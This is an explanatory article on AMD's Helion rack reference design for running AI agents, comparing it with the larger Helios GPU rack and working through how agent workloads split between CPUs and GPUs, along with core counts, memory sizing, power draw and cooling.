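# AMD Helion: a rack reference design for running AI agents

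## What did AMD announce at the 2026 OCP Global Summit?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American company that competes with Intel in general-purpose processors and with Nvidia in AI chips, introduced Helion on 12 October 2026 at the Open Compute Project (OCP) Global Summit in San Jose, California. Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, presented it in the opening keynote. Helion is a reference design for a data center rack, which is a blueprint for a cabinet of servers that manufacturers can build and adapt. It is designed to run AI agents, systems in which a model works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading the results.

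AMD gave two examples of what a manufacturer could make from the blueprint. One, for "hyperscalers" (the operators of the largest data centers), is a rack of only central processing units (CPUs), with up to 32,768 cores. The other, for ordinary companies, is an all-in-one rack that combines CPUs with up to 16 graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD plans to have the first configurations available in November 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale*).

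Schroth (2026) reported in *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores* that Su's keynote also included AMD's first EPYC server processor to use LPDDR, a low-power kind of memory. AMD calls the chip Verano and plans it for 2027. Su also said that Helios, AMD's much larger GPU rack, had entered production, according to Canal-AR's *Lisa Su en OCP 2026* (2026).

The summit drew a reported record of 15,000 attendees (Martin, 2026, *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*), and the organisers turned away anyone without a registration, even people who had already booked their travel. Intel brought CPU racks of its own, and *OCP 2026* (Vincent, 2026) lists CPU-intensive computing for agents among the themes that AMD, Meta, Arm, Broadcom and Nvidia took up that week.

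### Cores, racks and reference designs

A CPU runs the operating system and ordinary programs. A modern server CPU contains many cores, each of which can run its own program. AMD's current server family, the EPYC 9006 or "Venice", has up to 256 cores per chip. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications between big tables of numbers, so a GPU runs them far faster than a CPU. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. An agent also has work to do outside the model, such as executing code the model has just written or querying a database. This agent execution runs mostly on CPUs.

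A rack is a steel cabinet, usually about two metres tall, that holds servers stacked as flat trays, along with network switches, power supplies and, in many newer designs, pipes for liquid coolant. For decades most buyers chose their servers first and gave little thought to the cabinet. Large AI models made that harder, because dozens of GPUs that share one model need very fast links to each other and give off a great deal of heat in a small space. The chips, cables, power and cooling must be planned together. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* points out that a hyperscaler that picks an AI platform is also making decisions about network architecture, cooling, rack dimensions and electrical distribution.

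AMD designs chips and leaves most of the building to others. It acquired a server maker, ZT Systems, but by October 2025 it was selling that company's manufacturing business. A reference design still lets AMD shape the whole rack, because it can work out one complete arrangement and give it to partners. AMD (2025) named three groups that could use Helios this way. Original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), such as Dell and HPE, sell servers under their own brands. Original design manufacturers (ODMs) design and build hardware that other companies sell or use. Hyperscalers often order machines to their own specifications.

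These builders can depart from the blueprint. In a blog post the same day, AMD (2025) invited partners to extend the Helios design and combine AMD's chips with their own technology. Two racks based on the same reference design can therefore differ in speed, power draw and price. AMD warns of this alongside its Helios figures, and the same caution applies to Helion's. A published maximum is the most the design allows, and a given manufacturer's product may offer less.

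### The Open Compute Project and its rack formats

*OPC Global Summit* (Patrizio, 2026) describes the Open Compute Project as an industry initiative for more open, efficient and scalable data center hardware. Meta founded it. A company contributes a specification and other companies build to it, so buyers can get compatible equipment from more than one supplier. For Helios, Meta contributed the cabinet specification and AMD designed a system to fit it. AMD itself plans to contribute the specification for Helion.

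The 19-inch rack, the oldest of the common formats, is named for the width of the equipment it holds. OCP's Open Rack has a 21-inch equipment bay in a cabinet about 24 inches wide on the outside, according to Killian (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*. Cabinets for 19-inch equipment are commonly about 24 inches wide too, so the wider bay need not take up more floor space. Open Rack also measures height in open units (OU) of 48 millimetres instead of the conventional rack unit of 44.45 millimetres, which leaves a little more room in each slot for airflow or larger parts.

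Open Rack Wide (ORW), which Meta introduced in October 2025, is about 48 inches across on the outside, the width of two Open Rack cabinets side by side. AMD's reasons for the format, given in its 2025 blog post, are that a wider cabinet spreads the weight of the equipment over more floor and gives technicians easier access to the parts. Helios uses ORW, while Helion uses the narrower 21-inch format.

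Reports differ on which version of Open Rack Helion follows. Killian gives version 3 (ORv3), as does the Russian site ServerNews in *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026), which adds a height of 44 OU, or about 2.1 metres of equipment space. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* gives version 4 (ORv4). AMD's announcement, as Gibson relays it, mentions an OCP specification but no version number. ORv3 seems somewhat more likely because two outlets reported it separately, and one of them, ServerNews, names AMD's release as its source and gives a specific height. Both versions have 21-inch bays, but a customer who wants to put a Helion rack into an existing row of cabinets would still need to know the version before ordering.

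### Helios, the larger rack

AMD first showed Helios in public on 14 October 2025, as a static display at that year's OCP summit. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* calls it the company's first rack-scale reference design for AI. AMD launched Helios on 23 July 2026 at its Advancing AI event in San Francisco.

A Helios rack contains 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs in 18 trays, each of which pairs four GPUs with one EPYC CPU. AMD (2026) puts the rack's peak speed at 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 billion billion arithmetic operations per second, in FP4, a coarse format that uses four bits per number. In the more precise eight-bit format, FP8, the peak is 1.4 exaflops. The GPUs have a total of 31 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to keep very large models close to the arithmetic units. AMD lists the intended uses as training and fine-tuning frontier models and running inference at large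 scale.

Most of these figures had not changed since the first showing in October 2025, when AMD projected 2.9 and 1.4 exaflops and 31 terabytes. The exception is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPUs can read their memory, which rose from a projected 1.4 petabytes per second to 1.7 at launch. This is some evidence that AMD's early rack figures are reliable in general, though all of them are theoretical peaks.

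AMD compared Helios with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. Based on the two systems' specification sheets, AMD says Helios has 50% more high-bandwidth memory, 6% more memory bandwidth, 15% more peak FP4 speed and 50% more bandwidth for connections between racks. AMD also forecasts that Helios will process up to 30% more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads or writes) per dollar. That forecast covers only one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and one pattern of use, with 32,000 tokens going in and 8,000 coming out. AMD estimated how both racks would handle this workload and then applied projected hourly GPU prices.

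Reports also differ on how far along Helios is. AMD (2026) described it as "now in production" on the day of the launch, and The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would start by the end of the third quarter. The Next Web's *AMD's Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) gives a later schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Su's statement in the October keynote supports the earlier date. But "production" can mean anything from a first batch to full volume, so her use of the word does not show how many racks AMD's partners have delivered.

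Helios has many GPUs but relatively few CPUs, and Helion can supply more CPU cores. AMD's Helios brochure lists EPYC processors with up to 256 cores, so the 18 CPUs in a rack have at most 4,608 cores. The CPU-only Helion rack can hold about seven times as many cores in a cabinet half as wide. Tom's Hardware describes Helion as a complement to Helios, and Killian notes that customers can install it alone or with the larger rack.

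In a large data center, Helios and Helion would split an agent's work. The model runs on the GPUs in Helios and produces, for example, a short program and an instruction to run it. These go over the network to a Helion rack, where a CPU core runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The result goes back to Helios, and the model produces the next step. EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) likewise assigns agent tasks such as information retrieval to Helion's CPUs, and the training and inference of large models to Helios.

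Many customers will never need a Helios. Killian says that it is an incredibly powerful system for training frontier models and that most customers aren't doing that. A company that wants to run agents on its own documents with a mid-sized model could do all of this in the all-in-one Helion rack, because that configuration includes GPUs that run inference.

### AMD's stated aims

AMD calls Helion an "open blueprint". The rack supports open software, and once OCP has the specification, other companies can develop it further. In the keynote, Su argued that companies innovate faster when they work as an open ecosystem. Gibson also quotes Su about Helios: "It's not one company has all the best parts." Su expects data centers to need a mix of CPUs, GPUs and single-purpose chips, and wants to make them easy to combine.

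AMD has a commercial reason to hold this view. Nvidia is far ahead of both AMD and Intel in revenue from AI infrastructure, as Martin notes, and a buyer who can mix suppliers can add AMD's hardware without replacing everything else. The specification lets other companies build the cabinet and use its layout, but the most valuable parts still come from AMD. Both of its example racks use AMD CPUs, and the all-in-one rack also uses AMD GPUs. Contributing Helion to OCP also doesn't set it apart from its main rival, because MGX, the architecture behind Nvidia's NVL72 racks, is part of OCP too, as Killian points out.

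A second aim is to let customers run agents in "the IT infrastructure they already have", according to the announcement. Bob Venero, who runs the technology supplier Future Tech Enterprise, told Martin that some customers who let agents run without limits "blew through their token budgets" and were now considering running agents on their own premises with their own models. Helion's format suits such customers better than Helios's, which requires a double-width cabinet and liquid cooling. Helion comes in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions, and many older server rooms have only air cooling.

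Whether an existing building can take a Helion rack depends mainly on how much electricity the rack draws, and AMD said little about that in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, observed that the slides did not cover power or cooling, and suggested that the rack could be too much for traditional data centers. Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, reports that the design supports both kinds of cooling. But without a figure for kilowatts per rack, no facility manager could check the promise against a real building.

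The same gap affects the third aim. Dan McNamara, the AMD senior vice-president in charge of computing and enterprise AI, said that Helion would help partners "make efficient use of available power". A data center has a fixed supply of electricity, and any that goes to idle GPUs is unavailable for CPUs that have a queue of work. A customer who leaves out the GPUs it does not need should therefore get more done with the same supply. How much more would have to be measured, and AMD's slides had no power figures.

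McNamara mainly argued that hardware should match the workload. "Agentic AI is not a single workload," he said, listing personal agents, enterprise applications, code execution and complex workflows as cases with different computing needs. An agent that spends most of its time on long chains of reasoning keeps GPUs busy, while one that compiles and tests software needs many CPU cores between fairly short calls to the model. AMD's Helios design has four GPUs for every CPU, regardless of the agent. With Helion, the builder chooses the ratio and can leave out GPUs altogether, which makes sense only if agents create enough work outside the model to fill a rack of CPUs.

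## Why would AI agents need racks full of CPUs?

An agent's model only produces text, including its requests for tools. An ordinary program called the harness reads each request, runs the tool on a CPU and sends the output back to the model. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex work this way. Kanishka Chauhan, an analyst at Gartner, told Thomas that CPUs already handle much of the orchestration around GPU inference, so Helion fits an existing division of work. Whether that work needs whole racks of CPUs depends on how long the tools run and how many cores they use.

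### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes whenever a customer leaves the date field empty. The work alternates between the two kinds of chip:

| Step | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Waits | Reads the bug report, produces a plan and a command to search the code |
| 2. Start the sandbox | Creates an isolated copy of the project | Waits |
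| 3. Search | Finds the lines that handle dates | Waits |
| 4. Write the fix | Waits | Reads those lines and produces new ones |
| 5. Apply the fix | Saves the edited file | Waits |
| 6. Request a test | Waits | Produces the command that runs the tests |
| 7. Test | Compiles the program and runs the tests | Waits |
| 8. Check | Waits | Reads the test output, then returns to step 4 or reports to the developer |

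During these waits, a busy GPU processes other agents' requests, and a CPU core can run another agent's tool. Memory is harder to share because the agent's sandbox keeps its files and running programs between steps. The GPU also usually keeps its calculations for the conversation so far, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again.

Real tasks repeat this loop several times. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. Each request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. Requests took 4.3 minutes on average, but the median was about 38 seconds. The median model call produced only 214 tokens.

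Starting the sandbox can take longer than running the tools. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which covers 144 coding tasks, setting up the sandbox and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, the model took 40–45%, and the tools took 13–24%. Running tests used a lot of CPU and memory, while looking through files used little of either.

### How time and energy divide between the chips

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The energy figures count only what each chip used above its idle level.

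| Agent's work | Share of time on tools | CPU share of energy above idle |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a 115-gigabyte document collection | 81–89% | 61% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | 85–88% | 35–60% |
| Summarising web pages | 40–55% | 42–57% |
| Writing code | 25–65% | 10–33% |
| Mathematics with an online calculator | 12–23% | 11–18% |

Document search takes so much CPU time because the CPU compares each question with every entry in the collection. In the chemistry tasks, the CPU calculates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. This is faster for medium-sized molecules, and with those the model took more than half of the total time.

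For coding, much of the range comes from differences in GPU speed. Tools took 25% or 38% of the time on the machine with the slower GPU, depending on the set of tasks, and up to 65% on the one with the faster GPU. A faster GPU shortens the model's turns but not the tests, so the tools' share of the time rises even though each bug fix needs the same CPU work. The CPU does more work per hour, though, because the next command arrives sooner.

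Two of the study's authors work for Intel, which sells server CPUs. The team also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, which answer faster than the largest models and so make the tools' share look bigger. The energy shares leave out idle power, which was 140 watts for the Grace CPU and 142 watts for the H200.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found that tools take most of the time in document retrieval, but in its tests local tools took a much larger share of the time in coding than in web search. The agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet and ran the tools on a rented server. Local tools took 62% of the time in document retrieval, 39% in coding and 10.5% in web search. The web search agents spent another 49% of their time waiting for outside web services. They were among the slowest agents in the study and used the least CPU.

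In other measurements, the model takes a larger share of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models. Tools took up to 28.7% of the time in a set of general-assistant tasks, mainly because of web searches and page downloads, which need little computing. This team also includes an Intel employee, so an interest in selling CPUs does not always lead to CPU-heavy results. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for AMD, compared three open-source harnesses and found that tools took 13–48% of the time.

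In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, tools took about 60% of the response time, the highest figure from everyday use. But this is elapsed time, and a tool can take minutes without using the CPU much. The logged tool calls include questions to the developer and tasks handed to a second agent, whose model runs on GPUs. In Codex, most of the recorded tool time belongs to a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. Calls of more than a minute were 4% of all calls but made up 85% of tool time. Developers therefore spend a lot of time waiting for tools, but these figures don't measure how many cores the tools need.

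Searching large document collections and running scientific calculations are CPU-heavy. The CPU load of coding depends on the length of the tests and the speed of the model. Web agents can keep a CPU busy when they summarise pages, but their searches and calls to online services mostly involve waiting.

### From time shares to a number of cores

A simple formula turns these shares into hardware:

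cores needed = agents × share of time spent on tools × cores per running tool

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 300 agents each spend 40% of their time running tools, and each tool keeps two cores busy while it runs. The agents would need an average of 300 × 0.4 × 2 = 240 cores. That is about one 256-core Venice chip, a version AMD built for agent sandboxes, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

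On average, 120 of the 300 agents are running tools, but the number varies. If the agents work independently, more than 128 will be running tools about 16% of the time, leaving the chip short of cores. A shortage slows the tools quickly. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous coding requests from 64 to 128, the average tool call took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, while model calls took at most 1.2 times as long. A buyer therefore needs some spare cores, particularly because GPUs are expensive and have less work to do when the tools fall behind.

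Two cores per tool is probably too high for an average. *AgentLens* (2026) measured four agent frameworks and found that running tools kept an average of 1.01 to 1.34 cores busy (processor time divided by elapsed time). In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues gave a single coding agent four cores instead of one, and the median task ran only 3–5% faster. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz gave a 15% gain. They used a desktop processor and fairly short tasks, though, and a large software build can use many more cores.

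Choi and colleagues also measured average CPU use over whole requests, including the waiting, so two of the formula's three inputs can be skipped. Retrieval agents used 86%, coding agents 22% and web search agents 14%. These must be percentages of a single core, since a typical retrieval request peaked at one or two cores. At those rates, 300 agents would need 258 cores for retrieval, 66 for coding or 42 for web search. The illustration is therefore about right for document retrieval but nearly four times too high for coding.

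Operators often reserve more than agents use on average. *Beyond Energy* (2026) gave each agent's container 1.5 logical cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, based on observed use. A Venice core counts as two logical cores, so 300 such agents would reserve 225 cores, close to the illustration. They would also reserve 3.6 terabytes of memory, so a server could run out of memory before it runs out of cores.

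The formula should count only agents that are working. Zhu and colleagues found that people were reading, thinking or away for 92.3% of the time their sessions were open, while tools were running for only 4.8%. Three hundred such sessions would need about 29 cores, even at two cores per tool. Agents that work overnight without supervision would need far more, so the demand for CPUs depends a lot on how much people let agents do alone.

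### Why fewer cores might be enough

Many tool calls take very little time. According to *EffGen* (2026), a calculator call took 0.07 milliseconds and a minimal Python program in a sandbox took 28 milliseconds. An agent could make thousands of calculator calls in the time a model needs for one short reply.

Other tools spend their time waiting for remote computers, such as web servers, and more local cores would not shorten that wait. In *SPORK* (2026), tools took 19% of the time in one set of web search tasks and 37% in another that also involved browsing pages. In the second set, the median call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

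Better scheduling could save the most. Many systems reserve a fixed number of cores for each sandbox throughout the agent's task. Park and colleagues found in controlled tests that sandbox CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets many sandboxes share the same cores. It checks the model's replies and holds back any that would start a heavy tool until enough cores are free. To the agent, the delay looks like a slightly slower model. On a 64-core server, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as fixed reservations did. In one test, fixed reservations kept the server's CPU only 23% busy over six hours.

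If most operators shared cores this well, they could run the same agents on a fraction of the hardware. *SwarmX* (2026) describes a gain in production too, where a new scheduler handled up to twice as much work as the old one within the same time limits.

But sharing a server among more sandboxes can distort an agent's results. When Li and colleagues tested agents whose task was to make programs run faster, crowding changed the scores for identical programs by an average of 77%, compared with 4% under TideSand. The best rule for sharing also depends on the work. Choi and colleagues allowed only as many tools to run at once as there were cores, which made retrieval agents about three times as fast but slowed coding agents by a similar factor. Shutting down idle sandboxes can cost more than leaving them on. Park and colleagues calculated from Amazon's prices that doing so after every tool call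 would raise the total cost to 4.9 times as much, because of the charges for saving and restoring the sandbox.

Falling model prices also make CPUs a larger share of the cost of running agents. Li and colleagues compared the cost of running coding and other terminal tasks with three OpenAI models. Sandbox CPU and memory made up 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. Customers pay for idle sandboxes too, so a high share doesn't mean the cores are busy, but it gives operators a strong reason to adopt better scheduling. Cheaper agents may also lead people to run more of them.

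### Two forecasts of CPU demand

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Thomas that the AI industry expects the ratio of accelerators to CPUs to fall from 16:1 to 4:1 and eventually to 1:1. Omdia sells research to technology companies and doesn't sell chips, but Su was describing the expectations of an industry in which many companies sell CPUs. Su's published remarks include no dates or calculations to support the ratios.

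Helios already matches the middle figure, with four GPUs per CPU. One to one is much harder to justify with chips as large as Venice. In the illustration, each agent needs 0.8 cores on average, so a 256-core CPU can serve 320 agents. One such CPU per GPU would make sense only if every GPU served about 320 agents at once. Park and colleagues ran 32 agent sessions on one Nvidia H100 with a fairly small model, and the memory set aside for conversations was at times 97% full. At 0.8 cores each, those 32 agents would need about 26 cores. The agents on four such GPUs would need about 102, less than half of one Venice chip.

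Newer GPUs can serve more agents. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, according to Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026), against 94 on the H100 that Park and colleagues used. Larger models would take up much of that space, however. Document retrieval could come close to 1:1 on these assumptions if the model is small, while coding and web search probably could not. The ratio also counts chips and ignores their size, so 1:1 with 64-core CPUs would need only a quarter as many cores as 1:1 with the largest Venice. (It says nothing about whether the CPUs should sit in racks of their own.)

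AMD expects the market for server CPUs to grow from roughly $25 billion in 2026 to more than $200 billion by 2030, Converge Digest reported from the July launch. That is an eightfold increase, or about 68% a year for four years. AMD sells these chips and benefits if customers and investors believe the figure. Fierce Network advises caution about AMD's projections in general, because in a year the company's forecast for the AI accelerator market went from $500 billion by 2028 to $1.4 trillion by 2030.

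Large customers do see a need. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said at the same event that code written by agents "still needs to run somewhere" and that CPUs may now matter more than GPUs. Meta has a large purchase agreement with AMD, but it also pays for the hardware, so it has little reason to exaggerate its needs. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 29.1% of the CPU time and 42.7% of the GPU time used on a shared research cluster at Harvard. This demand came from a small share of the cluster's users.

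The measurements can't confirm AMD's $200 billion forecast, which covers all server CPUs, including those unrelated to agents, and depends on prices as well as quantities. They do cast doubt on the assumption that demand for CPUs will grow in proportion to the number of agents. AMD estimates how many agents a rack can run from its number of CPU threads, under what it calls a "theoretical workload". If each agent needed its own threads, every new agent would require more hardware, but when agents share cores, the same hardware can serve several times as many. For agents to make AMD's forecast come true, the number at work would have to grow much faster than operators learn to share cores among them.

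## What is inside the CPU-only rack, and how much power does it need?

AMD's headline figure of 32,768 cores is based on the largest chip in its current server family. Tom's Hardware identifies that chip as the EPYC 9996, a Venice processor with 256 cores, which works out to 128 processors per rack (32,768 ÷ 256). A Helion rack will have fewer cores if its manufacturer picks a smaller chip or leaves some slots empty.

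### The processor

The EPYC 9996 consists of chiplets, small pieces of silicon that share one package. A manufacturing defect ruins only one chiplet, not the whole processor, which makes very large processors affordable. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, uses its 2-nanometre process to make the chiplets that contain the cores. This recent process has smaller transistors, which need less energy for each operation.

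The cores are Zen 6c cores, which run the same programs as standard Zen 6 cores but take up less silicon, generally in exchange for a lower top speed. Each core can run two threads at once, so one thread can use the core's arithmetic units while the other waits for data from memory. A core running two threads gets more done than a core running one, but usually much less than twice as much.

A white paper by AMD (2026) gives the limits of the EPYC 9006 family. Multiplying by 128 gives those of a full rack:

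| | One processor | Full rack |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 256 | 32,768 |
| Threads | 512 | 65,536 |
| Memory channels | 16 | 2,048 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 1.6 terabytes per second | 210 terabytes per second |

The thread count tends to overstate how many sandboxes the rack can run well. Two busy programs on the same core slow each other down. Operators that run code from different customers also often keep each customer's code on separate cores, because a program can sometimes infer secrets from how another program uses the same core.

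Each CPU is connected to its memory by 16 separate paths, called channels. Each channel moves eight bytes per transfer and makes 12,800 million transfers per second, so together they move about 1.6 terabytes per second. That speed requires MRDIMMs, memory modules that read two groups of memory chips at the same time and combine the results. If all 256 cores read at once, each gets about 6.4 gigabytes per second. The 72 GPUs in a Helios rack can read their memory about eight times as fast as the 128 CPUs in a Helion rack. This is one reason to leave the model on GPUs, since producing text requires reading a large share of the model's parameters repeatedly.

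The processor also supports PCIe 6, a recent generation of the standard connection to network cards and solid-state drives. PCIe 6 is twice as fast as PCIe 5, which helps when hundreds of sandboxes on one server load files at the same time. The processor also supports CXL 3.1, which uses the same kind of connection to attach extra memory outside the processor's own memory channels.

### Many moderate cores or fewer fast ones?

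Most agent tools use only about one core, and many spend much of their time waiting. A chip with 256 moderate cores can run many of these programs without making them take turns.

Suppose a buyer could instead choose a chip with 128 cores, each 30% faster. With every core busy, the 256-core chip would do about 54% more work in total (256 against 128 × 1.3 = 166), but each tool would finish sooner on the 128-core chip. An agent that spends 40% of its time on tools would finish its whole task in about 9% less time. Adiletta and colleagues measured a gain of similar size in the median coding task, which ran 15% faster when they more than doubled the clock speed. An operator with thousands of agents working overnight would probably choose the extra capacity, while a company whose developers wait for each answer might prefer the speed.

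Faster cores also make sense when a program can't spread its work across many cores, as in some steps of building large software, or when a company pays for a database licence by the core. Searching documents also takes memory bandwidth. At 6.4 gigabytes per second, one core would need 18 seconds to read the 115-gigabyte collection that Raj and colleagues used. A chip with half as many cores and the same memory could give each core twice the bandwidth.

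The host CPUs that sit next to GPUs prepare data and keep the GPUs supplied, so a slow core can hold up a much more expensive chip. In its advice on planning infrastructure for 2027, AMD separates these CPUs from the ones that run sandboxes and warns that using one standard CPU for both jobs could leave one of them short of capacity. According to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs*, the 256-core sandbox chips in AMD's EPYC 9006 family use a socket called SP7, chips for the smaller SP8 socket suit more modest loads, and the 9006X series is for scientific computing and other data-intensive work.

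AMD sells all of these processors, so it gains if customers accept that they need several kinds. Still, the argument is sound, and it applies to Helion's own headline configuration, a rack full of EPYC 9996 chips. That rack suits sandboxes but is a less obvious choice for databases or GPU hosts. Helion's blueprint lets a manufacturer mix in other processors, though this lowers the core count.

### Fitting 128 processors into one cabinet

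AMD's announcement, as Gibson relays it, doesn't describe the layout of the trays, but the rack's height limits the options. If the rack has 44 open units (OU), as ServerNews reports, it must average at least 2.9 processors per unit to hold 128, even if servers fill all the space. Ordinary servers with two processors per unit would provide only 88 processors, or 22,528 cores.

Four processors per unit would work, with the servers taking up 32 OU and leaving 12 for power supplies, network switches and management equipment. Each tray might hold two small servers side by side, with two processors each, or a manufacturer could use 16 double-height trays with eight processors each. These layouts are guesses from the arithmetic, and a different height would change them. Space would be tight because each processor needs at least 16 memory modules next to it to use all its channels. A tray of four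 would hold at least 64 modules, as well as network cards, drives and some form of cooling.

Each tray holds four processors, so removing a tray for repair takes 1,024 cores (about 3% of the rack) out of service, along with every sandbox running on them.

### How much memory does the rack need?

AMD's core count doesn't indicate how much memory the rack contains. At an illustrative 2 gigabytes per core, a full rack needs 32,768 × 2 = 65,536 gigabytes, or 64 terabytes. With one module in each of the 2,048 channels, each module must hold 32 gigabytes. A buyer can't save much by leaving channels empty, because each empty channel reduces the memory bandwidth.

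Two gigabytes per core is a low figure. Cloud providers commonly rent out general-purpose machines with about 4 gigabytes per virtual CPU, which usually means one thread, and this comes to 8 gigabytes per core. The containers in *Beyond Energy* were larger still, with 12 gigabytes for every 1.5 threads, or 16 gigabytes per core. The costs below assume a made-up price of $10 per gigabyte:

| Memory per core | Size of each module | Whole rack | Cost at $10 per gigabyte |
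|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 32 GB | 64 TB | $0.7 million |
| 4 GB | 64 GB | 128 TB | $1.3 million |
| 8 GB | 128 GB | 256 TB | $2.6 million |
| 16 GB | 256 GB | 512 TB | $5.2 million |

Memory was scarce in 2026 and its price moved quickly, so knowing how the cost varies with that price is more useful than any one of these totals. Each $1 increase in the price per gigabyte adds about $65,500 to the smallest configuration and $524,000 to the largest. The largest modules also tend to cost more per gigabyte, so the real gap between the top and bottom rows is probably wider.

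Whether 64 terabytes is enough depends on how much memory each agent holds while it waits. If each held 12 gigabytes, the rack would run out of memory at about 5,460 agents. If each also used 22% of a core, as coding agents did in tests by Choi and colleagues, together they would keep only about 1,200 cores busy, less than 4% of the rack's cores.

The balance between the two resources has a simple form:

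memory each agent can hold = memory per core × cores each agent uses on average

With 2 gigabytes per core, coding agents that use 0.22 cores can hold only 0.44 gigabytes each before memory becomes the limit. Retrieval agents, which used 0.86 cores, can hold 1.7 gigabytes. A small sandbox that runs short Python programs could fit within those limits, but one that builds a large software project probably couldn't. (Agents that search the same document collection can share one copy of it, which helps.)

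An operator can reduce memory use by letting sandboxes share identical parts of their files and by moving the memory of idle sandboxes to drives, although saving and restoring a sandbox takes time and money. CXL could also help if a manufacturer uses it to let several servers share a pool of memory. Otherwise the operator has to buy more memory or leave some cores idle. For agents that spend most of their time waiting, a rack with half the processors and the same total memory could do nearly as much work.

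### Is 120 kilowatts a plausible figure?

AMD's white paper lists rack power first among the constraints on customers, but the October slides didn't include Helion's power figures. The only published figures come from EconoTimes, which reported on 12 November 2026 that the CPU racks are rated at about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 kilowatts with air cooling. The article doesn't name a source for these figures or give the number of processors in either rack.

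If 120 kilowatts covers the full rack, each of the 128 processors has a share of about 940 watts. That share has to cover the chip, its memory, network cards, drives, switches, pumps or fans, and the power lost in converting between voltages.

The previous generation's 192-core EPYC 9965 is rated at 500 watts, or 2.6 watts per core. At the same power per core, a 256-core chip would need about 670 watts. Sixteen memory modules at an assumed 10 watts each would add 160 watts, leaving roughly 110 watts for the rest. This budget is tight but realistic, and the newer manufacturing process may reduce the chip's share. So 120 kilowatts is about what one would expect for a full rack.

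The same reasoning suggests that the air-cooled rack can't be full. Sixty kilowatts among 128 processors is about 470 watts each, less than an EPYC 9965 needs for the chip alone. At 940 watts each, 60 kilowatts would power 64 processors, or 16,384 cores. Ordinary servers with two processors per unit would also fit 64 processors in 32 OU. The match isn't proof, but it makes 64 processors a reasonable guess for the air-cooled version. If that guess is right, the headline figure of 32,768 cores applies only to customers with liquid cooling.

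Another option would be to install more processors and run them more slowly. Lowering a processor's clock and voltage reduces its power more than its speed, so 100 slower chips could do more work on 60 kilowatts than 64 at full speed. But they would cost more to buy, and each tool would take longer to run.

A power rating is normally the most that the equipment should draw. A rack of mostly idle sandboxes may draw far less, although idle chips still use some electricity. Better sharing of cores lets an operator buy fewer processors, but each would then draw closer to its rated power. A facility manager has to provide for the maximum unless the operator sets a firm limit on the rack's power.

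A 120-kilowatt rack running at its full rating all year would use about 1.05 million kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $105,000, excluding cooling. Even the smallest memory configuration in the table, at its made-up price, would cost as much as six years of this electricity. For most buyers, getting that much power to one cabinet and removing the heat is therefore more likely to be a problem than the electricity bill.

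### Cooling with liquid and with air

Both example configurations come in liquid-cooled and air-cooled versions (李, 2026, *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架*). Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 120 kilowatts of cooling.

In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through metal plates that sit on the hottest chips. ServeTheHome reports that Helios needs 385 litres of coolant a minute to carry away up to 245 kilowatts of heat. If the coolant behaves like water, it warms by about 9°C on the way through. A 120-kilowatt Helion with the same temperature rise would need about 190 litres a minute.

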